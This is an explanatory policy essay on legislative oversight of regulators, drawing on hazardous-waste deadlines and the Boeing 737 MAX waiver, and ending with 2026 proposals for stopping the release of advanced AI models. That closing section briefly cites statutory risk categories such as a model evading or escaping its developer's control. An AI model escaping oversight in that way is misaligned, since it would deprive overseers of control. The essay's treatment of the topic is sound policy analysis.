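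No government-wide figure exists for late reports, but audits of two departments suggest that lateness is common. GAO found that the State Department missed a 120-day deadline for publishing international agreements and similar documents about half the time. Those it reported late to Congress were on average 2.3 monthly reporting cycles late, according to the website Legis1. Defense Department officials often take several months to identify a new reporting duty and assign it to someone, GAO found in a separate audit, so a 90-day deadline could pass before anyone starts writing the report.

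Agencies usually face no consequences for submitting a required report late. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) found that Congress kept poor records of the reports it received, did not pursue late ones and did not check whether anyone used them. The new collection should improve the records, but someone still has to read the reports and follow up on missing ones.

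Agencies have a much stronger reason to report if reporting gets them something they want. Under a 2018 defence law, for example, the Navy Secretary may waive a limit on how long a ship stays based overseas, but only by notifying the defence committees and giving reasons. An approval regulator would have the same incentive if its approvals took effect only after it sent the legislature the assessment.

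### Do hearings change what agencies do?

After failed Firestone tyres had killed more than 100 people, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for spotting defects by mid-2002. The agency was slow, and members of a House subcommittee sharply criticised its head at a hearing in February 2002. It finished the first phase nine months after the hearing. Members also complained at the hearing about an overdue rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The agency issued that rule in June, but a court struck it down because it did not meet the law's requirements, and the agency still had no valid rule in September 2004.

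Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, tested whether hearings generally make a difference. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012, using inspector general reports, GAO's lists of management problems, and editorials in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. For each criticism, he recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year, and whether the same kind of criticism of the same agency appeared in the year after that.

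In Feinstein's 2017 working paper, criticisms of agencies recurred 33.3 percent of the time after a committee hearing and 40.9 percent of the time without one, a relative fall of 18.5 percent. Committees may choose problems that are easy to fix, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Feinstein paired each of the 5,202 criticisms that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. Each pair concerned the same subject and came from the same two-year Congress. He also matched them as closely as he could on nine other factors, such as press attention and the political distance between the agency and the committee.

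Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 repeated criticisms a year. That looks too high, because a fall of 7.6 percentage points among the roughly 236 criticisms that led to hearings each year would prevent only about 18. The effect was also less certain for politically sensitive matters, such as new rules and an agency's attitude towards the firms it regulates, where the estimated fall of 14.6 percent was not statistically significant. Approval decisions are probably politically sensitive too.

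The study measures whether critics repeated their criticism, which is only a rough guide to whether the agency changed, since an editorial writer may simply lose interest once Congress has held a hearing. Matching also cannot remove differences that the data do not record, such as how much a problem matters to campaign donors. Still, hearings take less effort than passing a law, so even a modest effect may justify them. The study did not examine whether any regulator delayed an approval until its assessment was finished.

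### Getting witnesses and documents

If an official refuses to answer a congressional committee's questions, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Defying one is a crime, but the president's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

In December 1982 the House held Anne Gorsuch, the head of the EPA, in contempt for following President Reagan's orders to withhold documents about toxic-waste sites. The Justice Department sued the House instead of prosecuting her. A judge dismissed the suit, the administration gave Congress access to the documents, and Gorsuch resigned in March 1983. The House won because the scandal had become too politically damaging for the White House, and a dispute about one obscure chemical probably would not do as much damage.

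The European Parliament has weaker powers. Its committees of inquiry can ask for documents and witnesses but cannot punish a refusal. Britain's agriculture minister declined to appear before the committee investigating BSE (mad cow disease). In 2017 the chemical company Monsanto refused to attend a hearing on glyphosate, a weedkiller whose EU approval was up for renewal. Parliament responded with the strongest penalty it had, withdrawing the passes that let the company's lobbyists into its buildings.

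US drug law forbids FDA officials to reveal a company's trade secrets, except to congressional committees responsible for the subject. But few committee members can judge a toxicology study, and the outside scientists who could help them may not be allowed to see it.

Four members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority for unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate, and sued when it refused to release important parts of them. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled for the members, because the public's interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed the companies' commercial interests. Under a law that took effect in 2021, the authority must publish the studies behind an application early in its review, apart from limited confidential details, so any scientist can raise concerns about them before the decision.

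Classified material is harder to handle because a member who reads it in a secure room usually cannot discuss it with voters or show it to an expert who lacks clearance. Congress often asks for a public report with a classified annex, but an agency can put the embarrassing figures in the annex. The law should therefore list the figures that must be public, such as the number of products approved without a completed assessment, which will seldom reveal a secret.

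### A one-page quarterly report

The following invented report covers a regulator that receives 60 applications a quarter and began the year with 100 unfinished assessments.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Assessments completed | 50 | 46 | 40 | 34 |
| Assessments unfinished at end of quarter | 110 | 124 | 144 | 170 |
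| Approvals | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| Approvals without a completed assessment | 0 | 4 | 13 | 23 |
| Median days from filing to completed assessment | 170 | 190 | 220 | 260 |
| Median days from filing to approval | 200 | 195 | 180 | 160 |

The regulator is approving 12 more products a quarter, and 40 days faster, but the other rows show that it is doing so by approving products without a completed assessment. By the last quarter, these made up 23 of 56 approvals, or 41 percent. From July, the typical approval also came sooner after filing than the typical completed assessment did. A minister who saw only the number of approvals and the time they took would see only the improvement. A committee that read the second report could have asked about the first four approvals without a completed assessment before there were 40.

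The medians include only files the regulator has finished, so the row on unfinished work should appear beside them. If the regulator completes the easy assessments and leaves the difficult ones unfinished, its median will improve while the backlog grows. The law should also require the chief scientist to sign the page.

An auditor could then check a random sample of the files. In the last quarter, the regulator claimed to have completed assessments for 33 approvals. If three of those claims were false, an auditor who checked 20 files would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

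## When does a regulator believe the legislature's threat?

A committee that finds a regulator issuing approvals without a completed assessment can threaten a budget cut or a dismissal, but the threat will work only if the regulator expects the legislature to carry it out. Two American laws had mixed results. In 1984 Congress passed bans on dumping hazardous waste that would take effect automatically if the Environmental Protection Agency missed its deadlines, and the agency met the strictest deadlines, sometimes on the last day. In 2020 Congress set a date after which the Federal Aviation Administration could not certify airliners without modern cockpit alerts, but it exempted two Boeing aircraft two days after that date arrived.

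### The regulator's calculation

Suppose a regulator gains G by approving a product before its assessment is finished, perhaps because this pleases a minister or ends months of complaints from applicants. The regulator believes the legislature will respond, with probability p, by imposing a sanction that does it harm S. It will wait for the assessment only if pS is greater than G.

Suppose G, the officials' gain from approving the product, is 10. Dismissal might be a loss of 100 to them, but if they think it only 5 percent likely, their expected loss is 5 and they approve. Losing the money for a new headquarters might be a loss of only 20, but if they think it 80 percent likely, their expected loss is 16 and they wait.

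A legislature is usually less willing to impose a heavy sanction than a light one, because heavy sanctions also hurt applicants, patients and the legislature's own allies, so a heavier sanction can deter less. If the chance of punishment falls in a straight line, from 80 percent for a sanction of 20 to 5 percent for a sanction of 100, the best deterrent is a sanction of about 53. The legislature would impose it about half the time, so the regulator's expected loss would be about 26. The legislature should therefore choose a sanction that is large enough to matter to the regulator but that it would still be willing to impose.

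The legislature also has to find out what the regulator did. If it punishes 80 percent of the early approvals it discovers but discovers only half of them, the probability of punishment, p, falls to 40 percent. A sanction of 20 then carries an expected loss of 8, and officials approve early. A threat is therefore stronger if outsiders can easily verify the breach, as they can when an assessment is missing.

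The model treats the regulator as one person weighing gains and losses. Real officials also care about obeying the law and about the people their decisions might harm, so many would wait even without a threat. Others may be harder to deter than the model implies. A commissioner in the last months of a term, for example, can take credit for an approval and leave the budget cut to a successor.

### The legislature's calculation

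Carrying out a threat may anger firms, lengthen the backlog or cause a government crisis, and legislators have to weigh these harms. They often gain little immediately, since the product is already on sale. Suppose punishing the regulator would do the legislature 8 units of harm and bring 2 units of immediate benefit. If legislators considered only the case in front of them, they would not punish the regulator.

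They may still punish the regulator to protect their reputation. Suppose that backing down would cost the majority 1 in each later year, because regulators would ignore its warnings, and that each year it has a chance q of staying in power. Its expected future loss is then

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q).

If q is 0.9, this loss is 9. Punishment is then worth 11 in total, more than its cost of 8, so the threat is credible. If q is 0.5, the future loss is only 1, and the majority will back down. A regulator therefore has reason to check the opinion polls as well as the statute. A threat is also weaker if it would be carried out after an election rather than before it.

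Legislators can also damage their reputation by threatening too often. European Voice thought the Commission took the European Parliament's November 1997 deadline seriously partly because the leaders of the largest groups had refused to threaten immediate dismissal, which few people expected them to carry out.

A regulator also has more reason to believe a threat when the sanction is already in law than when it requires a new agreement. Suppose a new sanction needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing. All three will agree only 12.5 percent of the time. If the sanction is instead already in law and takes effect unless all three agree to lift it, it will take effect 87.5 percent of the time. With a sanction of 20, the regulator's expected loss rises from 2.5 to 17.5, enough to make it wait. In practice the three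 do not decide independently, especially if one party controls them all, so the difference will often be smaller.

A statutory hammer is a consequence that takes effect automatically when a regulator fails to perform a duty. Norway's Socialist Left party had similar leverage in its deal on seabed mining, because it could punish the government simply by withholding its votes from the next budget.

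### Hammers for hazardous waste

In 1976 Congress told the EPA to regulate hazardous waste by April 1978. The agency issued the main rules between 1980 and 1983, some of them under court order. Congress lost patience and amended the law in November 1984, adding 76 deadlines. Eight of them had "hammers", according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988), meaning that requirements written into the law would take effect automatically if the EPA missed the deadline.

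By April 1988, 66 of the deadlines had passed. The EPA had finished the work for three of the four deadlines with hammers and for 24 of the 62 without (39 percent). For the fourth deadline with a hammer, it had to rule on 150 requests from firms to make permanent their temporary exemptions for wastes they considered harmless. It decided 147 in time, and the other three exemptions ended automatically.

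The EPA met all three deadlines backed by a hammer, finishing one rule a week early, one a day early and one on the day itself. Without a hammer, it often finished late or not at all. Its guidelines on buying recycled paper were due in May 1985 and came out in October 1987. It had no plans to carry out a cement dust study due in 1983 under an earlier law, because it considered the subject unimportant.

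Four deadlines are too few to prove much. Even if hammers had made no difference, the EPA would have had about an 18 percent chance of finishing at least three of the four. Deadlines alone worked slightly better in another toxic waste law, the 1986 Superfund law. GAO found that agencies and others had met, or would probably meet, about half of the 87 deadlines that fell due by March 1989.

The land disposal rules are a better comparison because the EPA had to do the same kind of work under different penalties. Congress wanted firms to treat hazardous waste before burying it, and the EPA had to set a treatment standard for each type of waste.

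| Wastes | Deadline | If the EPA set no standard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal | Rule issued a day early |
| Certain toxic liquids and chlorinated or similar wastes | July 1987 | Ban on land disposal | Rule issued on the day, with the ban applying to wastes that had no standard |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Disposal allowed under stricter conditions | Some wastes left without standards |
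| Last of the listed wastes | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal | Rule issued on the day |
| Wastes listed after the 1984 law | Six months after listing | Nothing automatic | Deadlines missed |

A sanction that is certain to take effect can still fail if it burdens the regulator less than the work it is meant to force. For the first third of the scheduled wastes, Congress had provided what officials called a soft hammer. Firms could still bury a waste that had no standard, but only at a site that met the requirements for new facilities, and only after certifying that they had no practical way to treat it. The EPA let these restrictions take effect. Its August 1988 rule, *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes*, set standards for some of the wastes and explained how firms should handle the rest. The agency dealt with more of them in its June 1989 rule and finished in 1990.

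The penalty for missing the May 1990 deadline was a complete ban on land disposal. On the day the ban would have begun, EPA (1990) announced the last standards due, which covered 349 listed wastes and would cost industry an estimated $350 million to $440 million a year. But the agency did not finish standards for the wastes it listed after 1984, for which the law set no such penalty. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the EPA agreed to a timetable, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The first rule under that agreement came out in June 1992 and the last in 1998.

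Hammers probably explain some, but not all, of the difference. Congress also gave the EPA years to deal with the old wastes but only six months for each new one, and the agency was still working on the old ones when many of the new duties fell due.

The bans worked partly by changing what industry wanted. Firms that buried waste would normally gain from a late rule, since they could carry on as before. But if the EPA missed its deadline, the bans would have closed their landfills to that waste, so the firms wanted the EPA to finish. A law that stops approvals until the regulator completes its assessments similarly gives applicants a reason to want them finished, although applicants will also want them done quickly.

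The deadlines also protected the EPA from the White House budget office, which reviewed the agency's rules and sometimes delayed them. In 1986 a federal court ruled that the office could not delay rules under the 1984 law past their statutory deadlines (Environmental Law Reporter 1986).

### What the hammers cost

Work without a deadline suffered. The EPA estimated that about 2,500 waste facilities might be leaking and need cleaning up. Congress had set no deadline for the cleanup, and in 1988 the EPA had no timetable for it either. GAO warned that the work could last until 2025 and that contamination might spread in the meantime. The official who ran the waste programme until February 1988 told GAO that she could not meet every deadline with the staff she had. The EPA objected that her view was not the agency's, but her acting successor also said that work without deadlines got less attention.

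GAO preferred that the EPA set measurable goals and report on them to Congress. The EPA's record gives some reason to doubt that this would work. It had adopted a goal of 90 percent compliance at waste sites by 1989, but only about half the land disposal sites were complying. The EPA replied that sites where it had begun formal enforcement also counted toward the goal. A goal is not much of a threat if the agency can dispute whether it met the goal and loses nothing when it fails.

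Congress banned firms from storing untreated waste indefinitely, so that they could not avoid treating it, and the ban also applied to firms that could not comply. Nuclear power plants, hospitals and universities produced waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and for most of it nobody had an adequate treatment or enough disposal space. In 1991 the EPA decided that storing this waste was still illegal, but that it would give low priority to pursuing firms that stored it responsibly. Power companies challenged the decision and lost in June 1993. According to Jonesi (1993), in *Favorable Decision Upholding Radioactive/Hazardous "Mixed Waste" Storage Civil Enforcement Policy*, the judges wrote that Congress had meant "to provide draconian incentives" even if firms had "no choice but to violate the law".

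The ban thus remained law, but the EPA mostly declined to enforce it. Congress let the EPA postpone a disposal ban by up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat the waste. This probably made the disposal bans more credible, because nobody could argue that they would shut down an industry immediately.

### The deadline for the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The main cause of both crashes was flight software known as MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The pilots also faced several alarms at once, and investigators concluded that confusion had probably contributed to both accidents, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

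According to The Air Current, the 737 was the only modern Boeing airliner without a central system that ranks alerts by urgency and helps the crew decide what to do first. It lacked one because Boeing had kept much of its older cockpit. In a law of 27 December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without such a system, starting two years later. Boeing was still seeking certificates for two versions of the 737 MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Few people expected the ban to affect them, Aviation Week reported, because two years seemed long enough to finish. Then the FAA began to examine Boeing's work more closely, and the certificates were delayed.

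The ban met two of the conditions for a credible threat. Anyone could check whether a cockpit had the system, and the ban would take effect without another vote in Congress. But the penalty was out of proportion to a missed deadline. Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two aircraft, and in July 2022 its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. The ban would also have punished Boeing partly for delays caused by the FAA's greater care.

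AirInsight reported that Boeing lobbied for months for an exemption. Boeing argued that pilots who flew several versions of the MAX would be safer if the cockpits were alike, since different alerts might confuse them. This was reasonable, but the same argument would justify never improving the 737's cockpit. Relatives of people who died in the crashes opposed the exemption.

Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for aviation, wanted safety improvements to existing aircraft in return for the exemption. Congressional leaders attached the exemption and her conditions to a government funding bill, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022). A member who objected to the exemption would have had to vote against the whole budget. The bill became law on 29 December 2022.

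The exemption covers any aircraft whose maker applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In exchange, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires every MAX to eventually have two improvements or their equivalents. One is a system that calculates the wing's angle from other data, so that a single faulty sensor is less likely to mislead the crew. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed alarms. Boeing must pay for the changes, and the FAA must brief Congress on progress every quarter.

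Congress therefore backed down, but members who wanted stricter rules could demand a concession in return, because Boeing could not sell the MAX 7 and MAX 10 if Congress did nothing. Cantwell got improvements to aircraft already flying, which the 2020 ban had not covered. If the law had instead required a new vote to block the two models, Boeing would have needed only to prevent that vote.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, according to Gulf News' *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), and the MAX 10 on 20 October. KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that Boeing has 1,555 undelivered orders for the MAX 10 and expects to start deliveries in 2027. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, which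 also changed how the FAA assesses safety and pilots' behaviour.

Cantwell's conditions would have been safer with fixed calendar dates, because both deadlines depended on when the MAX 10 was certified. From October 2027 the FAA may not clear any newly built MAX to fly without the safety improvements, and from October 2029 nobody may fly an older one without them. The delay in certifying the MAX 10 therefore postponed safety work on the rest of the fleet, and airlines can fly unmodified aircraft until almost 11 years after the first crash. If Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, the deadlines would never have taken effect.

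Congress may again come under pressure to waive a deadline in 2029. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) commits the FAA to monitoring airlines so that they finish the work in time. If many do not, Congress will have to choose between grounding a large part of their fleets and granting another exemption. A daily charge for each unmodified aircraft, rising every month, would have been easier to enforce.

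### What research has found

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) why punishing a regulator after it defies the legislature often fails. Suppose that the House wants a regulator to require 12 months of testing before approval, the Senate wants 10 and the president wants 4. They compromise on a law intended to require 9. The regulator then starts approving products after 5 months. Both chambers would like to go back to 9, but the president prefers 5 and vetoes their bill. Unless two-thirds of each chamber would override the veto, the regulator can safely choose any period between 4 and 12 months.

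McCubbins and his colleagues concluded that legislators should control the agency in advance, through the procedures it must follow. Statutory hammers fit this advice because legislators set the penalty while they still agree. The evidence on procedures in general is weaker. Steven Balla (1998) studied a Medicare payment reform that Congress had designed to favour some kinds of doctor over others. He found little sign that the procedures made the agency more responsive to comments from the doctors Congress meant to help.

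In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan studied when legislators write detailed laws by comparing the length of laws on health care for the poor across American states, and of labour laws across parliamentary democracies. State legislatures wrote more detailed laws when they were in conflict with the governor and had the staff and time to do so. In parliamentary countries, laws tended to be longer under coalition or minority governments, whose parties had more reason to distrust one another's ministers. So legislators who trust the current regulator will probably write a vague law, which their successors will have to use against a regulator they trust less. The length of a law shows how hard legislators tried to control officials, but not whether officials obeyed.

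Dan Wood and Richard Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven American agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years and found that all seven responded to political pressure. Changes of leadership mattered most, and budgets, new laws and signals from Congress mattered less. The president chooses most agency heads and the Senate confirms them, so a legislature that wants careful approvals might achieve more at a confirmation hearing than by threatening the agency later.

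Threats also lose force when several committees make them, because an agency that hears different demands can choose the one it likes best. Using a survey of senior American officials, Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin (2014) found that officials saw Congress as less influential relative to the president when more committees oversaw an agency.

### Do unused threats work?

Legislatures rarely carry out severe threats, but the threats may still be credible. Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that agencies anticipate what legislators want and adjust before anyone has to punish them. They found that the kinds of cases the Federal Trade Commission brought followed the political views of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. Terry Moe replied in 1987 that the president, the courts and the commission's own leaders could also explain the pattern.

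The number of sanctions is a poor guide to whether regulators believe the legislature's threat. In the simple model, a regulator that believes the threat waits for the assessment before approving, so the legislature never has to punish it. Suppose that eight of ten threatened regulators see an 80 percent chance of being punished for approving early, and wait. The other two see a 5 percent chance, approve early, and are not punished. A researcher who studied only those two approvals would conclude that the legislature never acts, although its threats had stopped the other eight regulators from approving early.

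A threat may go unused because it worked, because regulators never wanted to hurry, or because the legislature never noticed their early approvals. To show that it worked, there should be evidence that behaviour changed when the threat did. The land disposal rules come closest, because the EPA met its deadlines when a ban would otherwise take effect and missed them when there was no consequence. Santer's early offer of reforms to the European Parliament in January 1997 may be another example.

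Officials can also guard against the wrong thing. If a regulator expects to lose its budget for a hasty approval but expects no punishment for a thin assessment, it may produce a thin assessment on time. A threat that was never carried out may then have changed the paperwork but not the approval decision.

### When the majority wants speed

So far we have assumed that the legislature wants the regulator to wait. Often its majority wants an early approval, because voters are asking for a medicine or a large employer is waiting for a certificate. The chance that such a majority will punish an early approval is close to zero. It may punish a late one, which raises G because the regulator now risks punishment by waiting.

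A legislative majority that wants faster approvals can also make more credible threats than one that wants more careful assessments, because anyone can see that a regulator missed a date, while judging the quality of an assessment takes expertise. The American drug-fee law relied on this when it put some of the FDA's fee income at risk over missed review dates, a penalty that Congress could plausibly impose. To make equally credible threats, a legislature that wants careful assessments needs a test of their quality that is as easy to check as a date.

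When the legislature's majority does not support caution, the regulator's caution depends on laws that earlier legislators passed. These laws can last a long time in the United States, where the president or either chamber can usually block a repeal. In a parliamentary system with a solid government majority, they may last only until the government decides to change them. Even in the United States, members can put a repeal into a spending bill that few of their colleagues dare to reject, as Boeing's exemption showed.

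Outsiders can sometimes enforce an old law when the legislature has lost interest. The Environmental Defense Fund got a timetable for the newly listed wastes because the law let it sue. Legislators who want opponents of hasty approvals to have the same right to sue must grant it before the majority changes. A minority in the legislature can also make early approvals public, which may worry the regulator's political supporters even though it does not punish the regulator.

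An elected majority is entitled to accept more risk than its predecessors did. If it thinks a product is worth releasing before the assessment is complete, it can change the law and voters can judge the result, but it should have to do so openly. A statute might say: "No exemption from section 5 shall take effect unless each chamber approves it in a separate recorded vote that names the product and lists the missing parts of its assessment." A later legislature could repeal this requirement, since no legislature can bind the next, but its members would still have to explain why they did not want a separate vote on the exemption.

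## Who can now stop the release of an advanced AI system?

In December 2026, a company can release an advanced AI model in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without a licence. The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model, and in June the US government used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks. Most of the proposals before Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model but would not require developers to get permission before release.

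China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under rules from 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice it must do both before a public launch. The assessment deals mostly with the content a service produces, especially political content. No country appears to require a licence that depends on a completed assessment of catastrophic risks, such as the system helping someone make biological weapons.

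A government power to stop a model's release differs from a licensing requirement mainly in what happens by default. Under a licensing law, the developer cannot release the model until it shows that the model is safe enough. If the government has only a power to stop releases, the developer can release the model unless the government shows that it is dangerous, which may require evidence that only the developer has. A government with too few reviewers would therefore allow some models to be released unexamined, as with American drugs before 1962.

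### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, but they can release the model without waiting for an answer.

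The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require changes. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer could still offer the model outside the EU.

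The European Parliament cannot order the Commission to restrict a model. The Commission can change the computing threshold only through a delegated act, which Parliament can block. Otherwise Parliament has only its general powers over the Commission, from written questions to a motion of censure. It could also sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would probably lose, because under the AI Act the Commission only "may" ask for a model's withdrawal, whereas in the endocrine disruptors case the law required the Commission to set criteria by a certain date.

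### Voluntary promises in Britain and America

Britain's AI Security Institute tests some advanced models before release, but only with the developers' agreement, and it cannot forbid a release. The British government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

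The US government has also relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. By early June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it could still release its model.

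California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI. The laws deal mainly with disclosure, outside audits and reports of safety incidents, and do not set up a licensing authority.

### How export controls took two models offline

Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

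Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain software or technology abroad. They can also apply when a foreign national gets access inside the United States. AI companies have users and employees from many countries, so a company that cannot reliably tell foreign nationals from Americans may have to switch a model off for everyone. Export controls can therefore in effect ban a release, but the government has to decide to apply them to a particular model.

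The law did not require anyone outside the administration to review the restrictions. Congress has no vote on individual export decisions, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies' decisions. A company can still argue in court that a restriction violates the Constitution, but the case could easily take longer than three weeks. The June episode shows that the government can act quickly against a model without having to make much evidence public.

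### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that also covered education, the workforce and other subjects. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

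The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the time it releases a model, the developer would have to publish a report that includes its own risk assessments and their results. Large developers would also have to file a yearly statement naming their owners and contacts. They could not lawfully operate a frontier model without this statement, but the bill gives officials no power to reject the statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

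The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful oversight, or a model evading control. The Secretary could also stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, which matters because a model can escape before it is released.

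The bill does not specify how likely the harm must be. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, far more than from a near-certain accident that kills 51. But the Secretary could act against the first danger only if a 1 percent chance counts as "material" and the danger as "present or impending".

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire an outside organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were good enough for its models' benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

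The assessors and the Secretary would apply different tests. An assessor might conclude that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, but the Secretary could not issue an emergency order unless the risk was also imminent. The developer would have to describe its response to the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would give an opinion on that response, but the model could remain on sale in the meantime.

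The Attorney General might have another way to stop a release. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a court could order them to do so. If a company promised in its framework not to release a model before testing it, the court could presumably enforce that promise. Developers would write their own frameworks, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements.

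The outside assessments would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first suitable assessor, developers would have up to a year to hire one. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the department licensed an assessor on 1 January 2028, developers could wait until January 2029. Unlike the hazardous waste law of 1984, the bill sets no automatic penalty if the department misses its deadline.

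### An order that expires by itself

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would begin as a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The Secretary could issue it without a technical assessment and, in urgent cases, without warning the developer. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison.

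The Secretary could have little time to issue a final order. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days, until 10 April, to rule on it. The provisional order expires on 15 April. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary does not issue it by then, the developer can release the model again, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts.

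This is the reverse of the default in American drug law today. Without the bill's expiry dates, an official could keep a competitor's model offline indefinitely on thin evidence. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so the 45-day limit is one of the developer's main protections. But if a serious danger took longer than 45 days to understand, the Secretary would have to make the finding before finishing the study.

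Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days and a twice-yearly report on the use of these powers. But Congress would not automatically learn when an assessor had warned of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary had decided not to act. Legislators worried about hasty releases would most need to know about those cases. State attorneys general could ask to receive such warnings, so Congress could easily add itself to the list.

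Under the bill, the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models.

The July text would prevent states from filling some of these gaps. It would bar new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The ban expressly covers any requirement that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" releasing a model, even though the bill would not create a federal licence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this ban and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

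Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Politico reported that the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

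### The competing proposals

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned about it in September. The bill would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

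Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The harm thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

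A judge is a better safeguard against political misuse than an official the president can dismiss. But the government would have to persuade the judge before it could stop the model, while the FRONTIER Act would let it stop the model first and argue its case later. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal if a model were about to help someone carry out an attack.

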